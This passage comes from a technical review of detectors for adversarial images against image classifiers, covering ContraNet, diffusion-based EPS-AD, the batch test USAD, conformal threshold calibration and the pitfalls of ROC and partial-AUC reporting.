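| PGD | 92.6% | 83.6% | 97.8% | 95.4% |
| BIM | 93.6% | 83.5% | 97.8% | 94.7% |
| EAD | 89.1% | 77.0% | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 92.5% | 81.5% | 99.1% | 98.5% |

The Carlini-Wagner and EAD results are the fairer test because training included neither attack. They are nearly as good as the results for the other attacks on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on GTSRB. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 3% lowers the detection rate by 9 to 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by at most about 3 points on GTSRB, where the traffic-sign classes have clear and consistent designs.

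*MixDefense* argues that false alarms are less harmful than they seem, because the detector should also flag clean images that the classifier has mislabelled. Yang and colleagues report that the classifier labelled 95.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With the detector added, 92.0% of clean images were either labelled correctly and passed or mislabelled and flagged. If the detector flagged exactly 5% of all clean images, these figures imply that it rejected about 42 correctly labelled images and 8 mislabelled ones in every 1,000. The classifier mislabelled 45 in every 1,000, so the detector caught fewer than a fifth of its mistakes on clean images. Many of the false alarms that Yang and colleagues show are on poor-quality images that people would also find hard to recognise.

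### ContraNet against informed attackers

*MixDefense* claims that attackers can't follow gradients through the classifier and ContraNet together, because the step that turns the classifier's scores into a single label has no useful gradient. Its tests against informed attackers covered only traffic signs and mainly showed that reconstructions kept following the predicted label. The much tougher 2022 tests showed that an attack can target the classifier and ContraNet at once.

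Those tests included Orthogonal-PGD, an attack other researchers had designed to defeat detectors. Yang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by up to 8 steps and setting the false-alarm rate at 5%. When the attack targeted all of ContraNet's components, 64% of attempts failed, meaning that the classifier still gave the right label or the detector flagged the image. Only 38% failed when the attack concentrated on the learned similarity measure, though allowing false alarms on half of all clean images raised this to 78%. ContraNet still did far better than the four other detectors tested, which stopped almost no attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

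Pairing ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier raised the share of failed attacks from 38% to 90% when the attacker knew about the detector. The 90% is probably too high, because the same pairing stopped only 85% of attacks from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that ignored the detector in this test. An informed attacker can also ignore the detector, so the strongest informed attack must succeed at least as often as an uninformed one. The informed test evidently missed some attacks that would have worked.

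Yang and colleagues also argue that a successful attack defeats its own purpose, because the image comes to resemble the target class. In their examples, the resemblance grows gradually as the permitted change increases to as much as half of the full pixel range. This argument can hardly account for most of the failures at 8 steps, where the attack can change a photograph only slightly.

ContraNet struggles to distinguish similar classes, such as breeds of dog, because reconstructions under the two labels look much the same. Yang and colleagues consider attacks between such classes usually harmless, but that depends on how the labels are used. ContraNet also needs about 17 times as much computation per image as the CIFAR-10 classifier it protected, although it would increase the computation for a much larger classifier by less than half.

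### Purification instead of detection

Defense-GAN and MagNet also reconstruct images, but they give the reconstruction to the classifier. This is purification, as is PixelDefend's repair of pixels. Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image that an ordinary GAN can generate, while MagNet uses an autoencoder trained to reproduce clean images. The reconstruction is meant to keep what the image shows and remove the attacker's changes.

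Reconstructing an image under the predicted label helps a detector, because a wrong label produces a visible mismatch between the image and its reconstruction. In purification, the same step would help the attacker. If a classifier mislabels a "6" as a "7", rebuilding the image as a 7 would confirm the mistake. Purification therefore usually uses a model that does not receive the predicted label.

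The two approaches also affect clean images differently. Purification raises no alarms, but it alters every image and may remove details the classifier needs, so it can lower accuracy on clean images, as PixelDefend did. These errors are harder to handle than false alarms because nothing distinguishes them from correct answers. However, purification may be more useful than detection when nobody is available to check flagged images, because it still gives an answer that is usually right.

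MagNet first flags images that have a large reconstruction error or whose classifier output changes too much after reconstruction, then purifies the rest. When Yang and colleagues tested it with a false-alarm rate of 5%, accuracy on clean images fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to 90.1% on MNIST. False alarms on 5% of images can account for at most 5 points of each drop. The remaining 2 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly 5 on MNIST probably come from purification, unless MagNet flagged more of the test images than intended.

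A more faithful generative model would damage clean images less, but it could also preserve more of the attack. With diffusion models, the defender can adjust this balance by choosing how much noise to add before reconstruction.

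## Detectors built on diffusion models

Adding noise to an image hides an attacker's small changes sooner than it hides what the image shows. At noise level $t$, a diffusion model's noisy version of an image $x$ is

$$x_t = \gamma_t x + \sigma_t z,$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise. As $t$ rises, $\gamma_t$ falls and $\sigma_t$ grows, until almost nothing but noise is left. At a moderate level a cat is still recognisable, but changes of a few steps per pixel value are mostly lost. The model then removes the noise and fills in detail typical of clean images, so the difference between this reconstruction and the input can reveal an attack.

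A diffusion model also provides the score, the gradient $\nabla \log p_t(x_t)$, which shows how to change each pixel value to make the noisy image more probable. Scores and reconstructions are closely related. The model's best single-step estimate of the clean image is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t + \sigma_t^2\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t)}{\gamma_t},$$

so a network that can denoise images also supplies the score.

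The amount of detail in an image may affect its score less than it affects its likelihood, because the score depends only on how the likelihood changes near the image. A photograph of dense foliage can therefore be improbable and still have a small score, if no slight change would make it much more probable. An adversarial change should move the image away from such a point and increase the score.

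### The expected perturbation score

*Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from an observation Yoon and colleagues made while studying purification, that clean images usually have shorter score vectors than adversarial ones. But the two groups overlap at every noise level, and detection accuracy depends heavily on which level is used. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on score length at a single noise level had an AUROC of 0.99 at level 5 of 1,000, but only 0.76 at level 50.

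Their detector, EPS-AD, averages over many levels. It makes noisy copies of the image at the first 20 levels for CIFAR-10, or the first 50 for ImageNet, and has a pretrained diffusion model compute the score of each copy. The average is the expected perturbation score (EPS):

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,T)}\big[\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\big]$$

It contains one number for each pixel value in the image, so it has a direction as well as a length.

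To show why this might work, Zhang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which clean images follow a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_x^2$ in every direction. Let $v_t = \gamma_t^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_t^2$. At low noise levels, an adversarial change $\delta$ shifts the score by about $-\delta/v_t$, while the scores of clean images vary by about $1/\sqrt{v_t}$. Adding noise usually increases $v_t$, which shrinks the shift faster than the variation, so high noise levels contribute little. The simplified case does not explain why very low levels are not enough on their own, as when EPS-AD used only the first five levels and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.70.

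EPS-AD then compares the image's EPS with those of clean reference images, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This measure of the difference between two distributions relies on a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two items are. A Gaussian kernel, for example, gives 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If $a$ and $a'$ come from the first distribution and $b$ and $b'$ from the second,

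$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

When the distributions are the same, items are as similar across the two groups as within them, and the MMD is zero.

With only one test image, the first two terms are the same whatever the image. The detector therefore ranks images by their average similarity to the $n$ references,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\big(S(x_i), S(x)\big),$$

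and flags those with a low value. This is kernel density estimation again, with averaged scores in place of the classifier's features and references from all classes instead of only the predicted one.

### What the diffusion model contributes

The kernel in EPS-AD includes a neural network, which Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 clean images and two sets of 10,000 FGSM examples, so the detector is partly supervised, although it was not trained on the other attacks in the tests. The table gives AUROC for ImageNet and the largest permitted change to each pixel value, in steps out of 255. The two norm-based detectors use only the length of the score and need no adversarial examples for training.

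| Detector | FGSM, 4 steps | BIM, 4 steps | PGD, 4 steps | PGD, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.710 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.817 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.879 | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.812 |
| Score norm, one noise level | 0.983 | 0.721 | 0.897 | 0.535 |
| EPS norm | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.998 | 0.615 |
| EPS-AD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 |

Averaging over noise levels helped in every column. At the smallest changes, however, the length of the averaged score detected attacks poorly, and only the kernel, which was trained on changes of exactly this size, gave good results. The kernel still needed the averaged scores, because its AUROC was only about 0.71 on raw images. This comparison is clearer evidence that the generative model helps than Wang and colleagues gave for their GAN.

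EPS-AD does not use the classifier, so its performance depends little on which network the attacker targeted. When the PGD examples came from a different network than the one used to prepare the other detectors, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.98 to 0.77, while EPS-AD's stayed at 1.00. EPS-AD also worked on CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Without the classifier, however, it cannot check whether the predicted label fits the image. It looks for signs of alteration, and grain or compression in a legitimate photograph might look similar. The tests did not include such photographs.

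Zhang and colleagues report AUROC but no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. An AUROC of 0.964 is consistent with any detection rate from 27% to 100% at 5% false alarms. This omission matters even more in their white-box test on CIFAR-10, where the PGD attack was also optimized to keep the detection statistic low. With the most weight on evasion, the AUROC was 0.915, which is consistent with detecting no attacks at false-alarm rates of up to 8%.

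Only 4% of images fooled the classifier at that weight, compared with 96% when the attack ignored the detector. Zhang and colleagues conclude that evading the detector makes it harder to fool the classifier. But they do not report success rates at lighter weights, and an attacker would choose one of these to balance the two goals. Their attacks also took only five gradient steps, so a longer search might do better.

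Detection took 0.043 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 2.4 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics card. Reducing ImageNet images to 128 by 128 pixels cut the time to 0.78 seconds, which is still slow for a busy system. At that size, the AUROC was 0.999 on the one attack tested.

### Detectors that use denoising or reconstruction

*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studies robots that predict future video frames before acting. Its detector uses a simpler statistic of the same kind, the size of the model's own denoising prediction at low noise levels. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 62% of the weakest attacks and all of the stronger ones. When the attacker also tried to evade the detector, the damage to the predicted frames fell from 0.279 to 0.064 on the paper's scale. The paper concludes that an attacker cannot both evade the detector and corrupt the prediction. This conclusion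 may not apply to image classifiers, where an attack only has to push an image across a class boundary.

Reconstruction with a diffusion model can also reveal adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) describes a detector that passes images through a diffusion model and uses the transformed versions to classify them as clean or adversarial. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), which combines a statistical detector with a denoiser, warns that even powerful diffusion models may estimate the density of clean images inaccurately.

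Detectors of AI-generated images separate generated images from real ones, a different task, but their failures are a reason for caution about relying on reconstruction error. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) reduced the accuracy of three such detectors to nearly 0% by changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports the same weakness in detectors that need no training.

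### Testing a batch of images

EPS-AD applies MMD to one image at a time, but statisticians normally use it to compare two sets of samples. A batch test checks whether a set of incoming images comes from the same distribution as a set of clean references. This can combine weak evidence from many images, but an alarm applies to the whole batch and does not identify which images are adversarial.

The error rates also now count batches instead of images. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a single-image detector flags about 50 of 1,000 clean images. A test on batches of 50 flags about one of the 20 batches. A system that withholds the entire batch therefore still withholds about 50 images, but a person would have one alarm to investigate instead of 50.

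In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner used their own attack to repeat an experiment by Grosse and colleagues, which tested batches of images using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and found that the test was ineffective. They argued that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Gao, Liu and colleagues replaced the Gaussian kernel with one trained to maximise the chance of detection, and allowed for possible dependence between adversarial examples in a batch. With these changes, MMD did distinguish adversarial from clean images.

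### USAD

USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection) is a recent batch test that uses no diffusion model or other generative model. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, take features from the classifier's last hidden layer and compare a batch $Y$ with clean references $X$. They argue that MMD mainly detects shifts in the average, whereas attacks often change how widely the features spread. Their first statistic, variance discrepancy (VD), measures this spread. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set $Z$ is one minus the average similarity between two different images in it:

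$$V(Z) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Z|(|Z|-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k\big(f(z_i), f(z_j)\big), \qquad \mathrm{VD} = \big(V(X) - V(Y)\big)^2,$$

where $f$ gives the features. If the average similarity is 0.6 among the references and 0.5 in the batch, VD is $(0.4-0.5)^2 = 0.01$. A batch that is unusually uniform also raises VD.

The second statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), compares how image features vary under noise. USAD makes 200 copies of each image, adds faint random noise to each copy, and computes the covariance matrix of their features. Adversarial examples tend to lie near a class boundary, so their features should be less stable under noise. PCD is the squared MMD between the batch's covariance matrices and those of the references.

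USAD combines the two statistics into

$$\mathcal{T} = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u, \qquad u = (\mathrm{VD}, \mathrm{PCD})^\top,$$

where $\Sigma$ records how VD and PCD vary together when both sets are clean. A statistic that fluctuates a lot on clean images therefore counts for less.

To set the threshold, USAD pools the references and the batch, shuffles them into two new sets 100 times and recomputes $\mathcal{T}$ each time. It flags the batch if the original value exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled values. If the batch has the same distribution as the references, the original split is equivalent to another random split, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. This guarantee does not cover clean images from another source. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10, VD alone flagged 9.8% of clean batches and PCD alone flagged 7.8%.

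The table shows USAD's detection rates at the 5% setting for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each batch consisted of 50 adversarial images that fooled the classifier. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

| Largest change per pixel value | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | BIM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 75% | 64% | 22% | 20% | 14% |
| 2 steps | 99.8% | 98% | 81% | 63% | 31% |
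| 4 steps | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

FGSM was the hardest of these attacks to detect, although it is the crudest, so an attack that is strong against a classifier is not necessarily hard to detect. On CIFAR-10, USAD flagged every batch of ten PGD examples with changes of up to 4 steps. The MMD test by Gao and colleagues, applied to classifier features, flagged 29% of these batches.

### Informed attackers and diluted batches

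Zhou and colleagues also ran a white-box version of PGD on CIFAR-10, designed to keep the detection statistic low. The detection rate fell from 100% to 82% for batches of 10 but was still 99.8% for batches of 20. With VD alone, the rate for batches of 10 fell from 100% to 19%, while with PCD alone it fell from 49% to 39%. The attack apparently restored a normal spread of features more easily than a normal reaction to noise.

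USAD's near-perfect results against informed PGD do not hold for informed attacks in general. It detected only 45% of batches of 50 adversarial examples from an informed Carlini-Wagner attack. This attack took 200 steps instead of five, and its changes were far smaller, with an average $L_2$ size of 0.072, compared with up to 0.87 when every pixel value changes by 4 intensity levels. Part of the drop in detection may therefore come from the smaller changes rather than from deliberate evasion.

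Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of attack against the single-image detector from *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024), which had a reported AUROC of 0.993 on ImageNet against an attack it was not trained on. The detector caught none of the adversarial examples. They did not test EPS-AD because, they said, single-image detectors make a different kind of decision and offer no explicit control of false alarms.

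An attacker can also evade a batch test by mixing adversarial images with clean ones. The next table gives the share of CIFAR-10 batches that USAD flagged when only some of the images were adversarial. The attack was ordinary PGD with changes of up to 8 steps, and USAD used 100 clean references.

| Adversarial share of the batch | Batches of 50 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
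| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

One adversarial image in a batch of 50 is a share of 2%, and USAD flagged such batches no more often than it is allowed to flag clean ones. Larger batches help only up to a point. With $n$ references, $m$ incoming images and an adversarial share of $\eta$, the strength of the evidence grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\eta^2.$$

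Halving the adversarial share therefore requires about four times as much data. With 100 references, the fraction cannot exceed 100 however large the batch is, so the defender also needs more references.

Batch tests are better suited to attacks that involve many images, such as a series of altered images from one source or an altered video. In a small test on 65 attacked videos, the method detected 81.5% of them using 40-frame clips, with no false alarms.

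Zhou and colleagues suggest running a single-image detector on flagged batches to find the adversarial examples. This could also make a slow detector practical. EPS-AD would need about two minutes for 50 ImageNet images, while USAD took 0.77 seconds to test a batch of that size. Running EPS-AD only after an alarm would reduce the average time for a clean batch to about seven seconds, at USAD's 5% false-alarm rate. However, it would miss isolated attacks that EPS-AD might have caught, because USAD would rarely flag the batches containing them.

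## Setting the threshold and measuring false alarms

USAD sets its threshold by shuffling incoming images with clean ones, so it needs a batch of incoming images. A detector that tests one image at a time usually sets its threshold using the scores of a separate set of clean images, called the calibration set.

### Calibration on held-out clean images

Suppose again that higher scores are more suspicious. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below a target $\alpha$, the defender scores $n$ clean images, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score in position

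$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold. With 999 images and a target of 5%, $k$ is 950, so 49 calibration images score above the threshold. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use this quantile rule for RLT, a detector that checks whether a classifier's inner layers are consistent with each other.

The same rule can be written as a p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the conformal p-value, which for a score $s(x)$ is

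$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the calibration images. If nine of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%. Flagging every image with a p-value of at most $\alpha$ gives the same decisions as the quantile rule. The 1 in the numerator counts the new image itself. Without it, an image that scored higher than the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, and the detector would flag it however strict the target.

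*Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which concerns anomalies in tables of data, treats this calibration as a wrapper for any score. The guarantee depends only on how the scores rank. If the new image is clean and comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. In the example, it therefore has a 50 in 1,000 chance of ranking in the top 50, which is where the detector flags images. Formally, the guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption, but photographs from a new camera may not.

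Song and colleagues' p-value for PixelDefend had the same form, except that they ranked each input among the PixelCNN's training images. A model often fits its training images slightly better than new ones, so new clean images can seem too unusual and cause extra false alarms. The effect was evidently small in their test, but conformal calibration avoids it by using images that were not used in training. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a third set of clean images, because the threshold is chosen to bring the rate on the calibration set close to the target.

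A conformal p-value of 1% does not mean that the image has a 99% chance of being adversarial. *ConformalGuard* (2026) makes the same point about a phishing filter, and adds that calibration does not improve the ordering of the scores. A detector that assigns scores at random can have a perfectly calibrated false-alarm rate of 5%, but will catch only 5% of attacks.

With $n$ calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. For 100 images this is about 1%, so if the target false-alarm rate is 0.5%, the rule sets an infinite threshold and the detector never raises an alarm.

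### How far one calibration set can miss

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. With the one set actually drawn, the true false-alarm rate may be above or below the target. If scores vary continuously and the images are independent, this rate follows a known distribution, which Bates and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$\mathrm{FPR} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

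The relative spread of the true false-alarm rate is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so it depends on the number of calibration images above the threshold. With 1,600 images and a target of 1%, there are only about 16, and the standard deviation is a quarter of the target. The chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5% is then about 3%. The spread is much larger with very small calibration sets. SAEgis, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), uses a threshold set for a 2% false-alarm rate on 100 clean images, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores.

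A defender who needs more certainty about the false alarm rate can use a stricter threshold. Bates and colleagues derive adjusted p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, instead of only on average. With 1,000 calibration images, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. A detector with a 3% false alarm target would then pass an image it would otherwise have flagged, and some attacks will also get through this way.

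Yun and colleagues set RLT's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, then measured a rate of 5.58% on another 5,000 (95% interval 4.98% to 6.25%). The excess of 0.58 percentage points is consistent with the guarantee, because the threshold and the measurement each depend on a random sample of 5,000 images, and together these samples leave an uncertainty of about 0.9 percentage points.

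### How many clean images a measurement needs

Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 clean images. The standard error of the measured rate $\hat p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.1\%,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. That is precise enough for most comparisons between detectors. But the standard test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain only 10,000 images each, and the relative precision gets worse for lower rates. A measured 0.1% rests on ten images.

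If the detector flags nothing at all, the formula gives an error of zero, which is clearly wrong. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate $p$ could be while still leaving a 5% chance of no alarms:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A test with no false alarms on 10,000 clean images shows only that the false alarm rate is below about 0.03%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a test needs about 300,000 clean images with no false alarms.

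This is the "Rule of 3" in *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, Mansfield and Wayman's (2002) guide to testing systems such as fingerprint readers. The guide also gives a "Rule of 30" for measuring a rate instead of only bounding it. To be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one, a test needs at least 30 errors. That means 3,000 images for a rate of 1% and 3 million for a rate of 1 in 100,000.

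Both rules are optimistic because they assume independent samples. Ten samples from each of a hundred people give less certainty than one sample from each of a thousand. Frames from one video or photographs of one street also give less certainty than the same number of unrelated images, because a detector that wrongly flags one will probably flag many of the others.

### ROC curves and the area under them

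A false-alarm rate has to be read together with a detection rate, and combining the two into a single accuracy figure hides too much. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* gives the example of a detector with 60% accuracy. If half the images are adversarial, that detector might catch 20% of attacks with no false alarms, which could be useful, or it might catch every attack but flag 80% of clean images, which would make it useless in almost any system.

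A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and it never falls as the false-alarm rate increases. Random flagging produces a diagonal line, and a perfect detector's curve reaches the top left corner. Only the order of the scores matters, so taking logarithms or rescaling them in any other way that keeps their order leaves the curve unchanged. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends a ROC curve for any defence that can refuse an input.

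Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, the AUC or AUROC. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) uses it to avoid choosing a threshold, since the right one depends on how the user weighs the two errors. But the area also includes thresholds that nobody would use. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, shows two curves with the same AUC. With the false-alarm rate held below 10%, one detector reaches a detection rate of 80% and the other only 50%.

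The full AUC becomes less informative as the required false-alarm rate falls. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) discusses intrusion detection in computer networks, where only false-alarm rates up to 1 in 10,000 may matter. In that case, 99.99% of the range the AUC covers is irrelevant. The paper also gives an example of two detectors in which the one with the higher AUC does worse in the useful range. For this reason, security researchers often plot false-alarm rates on a logarithmic scale, according to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023). This scale gives rates between 0.1% and 1% as much space as rates between 10% and 100%.

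Another option is to measure only the part of the area under the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate is acceptable. The acceptable range depends on the use. In medicine, according to *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019), screening tests need a very low false-alarm rate, while a diagnostic test for a fatal disease may have a somewhat higher one if it catches many more cases. Wang and colleagues chose pAUC-0.2, which covers false-alarm rates below 20%, and *ML-LOO* (2019) includes ROC plots over the same range.

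### What a pAUC-0.2 of 0.1881 guarantees

D-AD's score of 0.1881 against high-confidence attacks on CIFAR-10, equivalent to an average detection rate of 94%, is 0.0119 below the maximum of 0.2. The worst case for a user who can accept only very few false alarms is a curve that stays at zero up to a false-alarm rate of 1.19% and then jumps to 100%. Its area is

$$(0.2 - 0.0119) \times 1 = 0.1881,$$

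exactly the reported score. The result is therefore compatible with no detection at all below 1.19% false alarms. This would happen if 1.19% of clean images looked more suspicious than every adversarial example.

The same reasoning limits the detection rate $d$ at any false-alarm rate $f$ below 0.2. Since the curve can't fall and can't exceed 100%, a score of $A$ implies

$$1 - \frac{0.2 - A}{f} \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{A}{0.2 - f},$$

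with 0 and 100% as outer limits. The table applies this to D-AD and to ADA, which scored 0.1593 on the same attacks.

| False-alarm rate | Possible detection rate of D-AD | Possible detection rate of ADA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0–99% | 0–84% |
| 5% | 76–100% | 19–100% |
| 10% | 88–100% | 59–100% |

Real curves rarely jump like the worst-case curve, so D-AD probably catches many attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the score doesn't show this, or even that D-AD does better than ADA at that rate. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) criticises scores of this kind because they include parts of the curve where detection is unacceptably low, and proposes a minimum detection rate as a second limit.

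Reporting the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is more direct. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* suggests reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms, and preferably the whole curve, because the ranking of two detectors can change along it. Yun and colleagues compared RLT with an earlier detector, BEYOND, on Orthogonal-PGD attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 0.01. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, BEYOND stopped 88.4% of attacks and RLT stopped 75.4%. At 50%, RLT was slightly ahead, with 99.6% against 98.8%.

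### Which clean images count

The measured false-alarm rate also depends on which images the researchers count as clean. Wang and colleagues used only correctly labelled images, which excluded less than 1% of the test images in MNIST and about 7% in CIFAR-10, but about 39% in Tiny-ImageNet.

The excluded images are probably the most likely to set off false alarms. On CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues' classifier labelled 92.5% of clean images correctly, and 88.7% were both labelled correctly and passed by RLT at a 5% false-alarm rate. If RLT flagged exactly 5% of all clean images, correctly labelled images made up 3.8 points of that and mislabelled images 1.2 points. That means it flagged about 4% of the correctly labelled images and 16% of the mislabelled ones.

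If the same fourfold difference held for a detector on Tiny-ImageNet, a false-alarm rate of 5% on correctly labelled images would mean 20% on the others, and about 11% overall:

$$0.61 \times 5\% + 0.39 \times 20\% \approx 10.9\%.$$

On CIFAR-10 the overall rate would be only about 6%. The true figures for D-AD are unknown, but a large difference is plausible because D-AD flags images on which its discriminator disagrees with the classifier. A good discriminator should often disagree when the classifier mislabels a clean image.

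When a detector flags a clean image that the classifier has mislabelled, the alarm is false if its purpose is to reveal an attack, but correct if its purpose is to withhold wrong answers. Qin and colleagues take the second view in their tests on clean and corrupted digits, counting a mislabelled digit as an error only if the detector misses it. Their capsule network mislabelled 0.6% of clean MNIST digits, and the detector caught about two-thirds of these mistakes, leaving 0.2% of the digits mislabelled and unflagged. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector would flag about 500 of the 10,000 test digits, and only about 40 of those would be mislabelled.

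With a system-level measure, there is no need to decide whether flagging a mislabelled clean image is a false alarm. Yun and colleagues and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) count a clean image as a success only if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector passes it. A mislabelled image is therefore a failure whether or not the detector flags it. This measure is useful for comparing complete systems, but it treats a withheld answer as no better than a wrong one. Reporting separate false-alarm rates for correctly and incorrectly labelled images, with the size of each group, lets readers count flags on mislabelled images either way.

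### False-alarm rates that differ by class

An average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between classes. Suppose a detector flags 2% of clean images in nine equally common classes and 32% in the tenth. Its overall false-alarm rate is 5%, so the threshold would still meet a 5% target under conformal calibration. False alarms are a particular risk for varied classes, such as dogs of many breeds, if the generative model represents them poorly.

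One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each predicted label, calibrated on the clean images that receive that label. The conformal guarantee then applies within each predicted label. This doesn't equalise false-alarm rates between true classes, because the detector has access only to the predicted label, but predicted and true labels mostly match when the classifier is accurate.

Setting a separate threshold for each label requires many more clean images. If 10,000 images are spread evenly over ten labels, each threshold is based on 1,000, so a 1% false-alarm target depends on about ten images per label. Wang and colleagues report 25 evaluation images per class for Tiny-ImageNet. With 25 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/26, or 3.8%, so no class could have a 1% target.

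### Several detectors joined by "or"

Some systems flag an image if any of several detectors flags it. Wang and colleagues mention an early detector of this kind, with one stage for each of several layers of the classifier. ContraNet and the 2020 capsule detector also combine three checks this way.

Suppose that three detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 5%. If they all flag the same clean images, the combined rate is still 5%. If they never flag the same clean image, it is 15%. If their false alarms are independent, it is

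$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14.3\%.$$

A combination of detectors can look much better than its parts merely because it flags more images, which raises the detection rate along with the false-alarm rate. A fair comparison holds the combined false-alarm rate fixed.

Dividing the target false-alarm rate by the number of detectors guarantees that the combined rate stays within the target. Three detectors at 1.67% each can't exceed 5% together, but if their false alarms overlap, the combined rate will be well below 5% and the system will miss attacks it could have caught. It is usually better to merge the scores into one and calibrate the merged score. RLT, for example, puts its two scores on a common scale, adds their squares and sets a single threshold on the sum, which automatically accounts for any overlap.

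Combining conformal p-values from many images can produce more false alarms than intended. Fisher's method, a standard way to test a batch, adds up the logarithms of the p-values and assumes that the p-values are independent, but they all depend on the same calibration set. If the scores in that set are unusually low, every incoming image looks too suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that with large samples and three times as many test images as calibration images, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%, and they derive a correction. USAD's shuffling avoids the problem because it includes the clean references in every reshuffle.

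### Why published rates cannot be ranked side by side

Published detectors use very different false-alarm rates, and the results they report at those rates measure different things.

| False-alarm rate | Detector | Result reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | PixelCNN, tested by Uesato and colleagues | Share of altered images flagged |
| 2% | SAEgis | Precision and recall on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images |
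| 5% | Capsule network of Qin and colleagues | Share of attempts that fool the classifier undetected |
| 5% | RLT of Yun and colleagues | Share of attacks that the classifier or the detector stops |
| 14% | D-AD of Wang and colleagues, informed attacker | Share of attempts that produce the chosen label undetected |
| 0–20% | D-AD, uninformed attacker | Area under the ROC curve for successful attacks |

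Allowing more false alarms raises the detection rate, but how much depends on the detector and the attack. When Yun and colleagues raised RLT's false-alarm rate from 5% to 25%, its detection rate rose from 85% to 99% for FGSM but only from 89% to 92% for AutoAttack. No general formula can therefore convert a detection rate measured at 14% false alarms into one at 5%.

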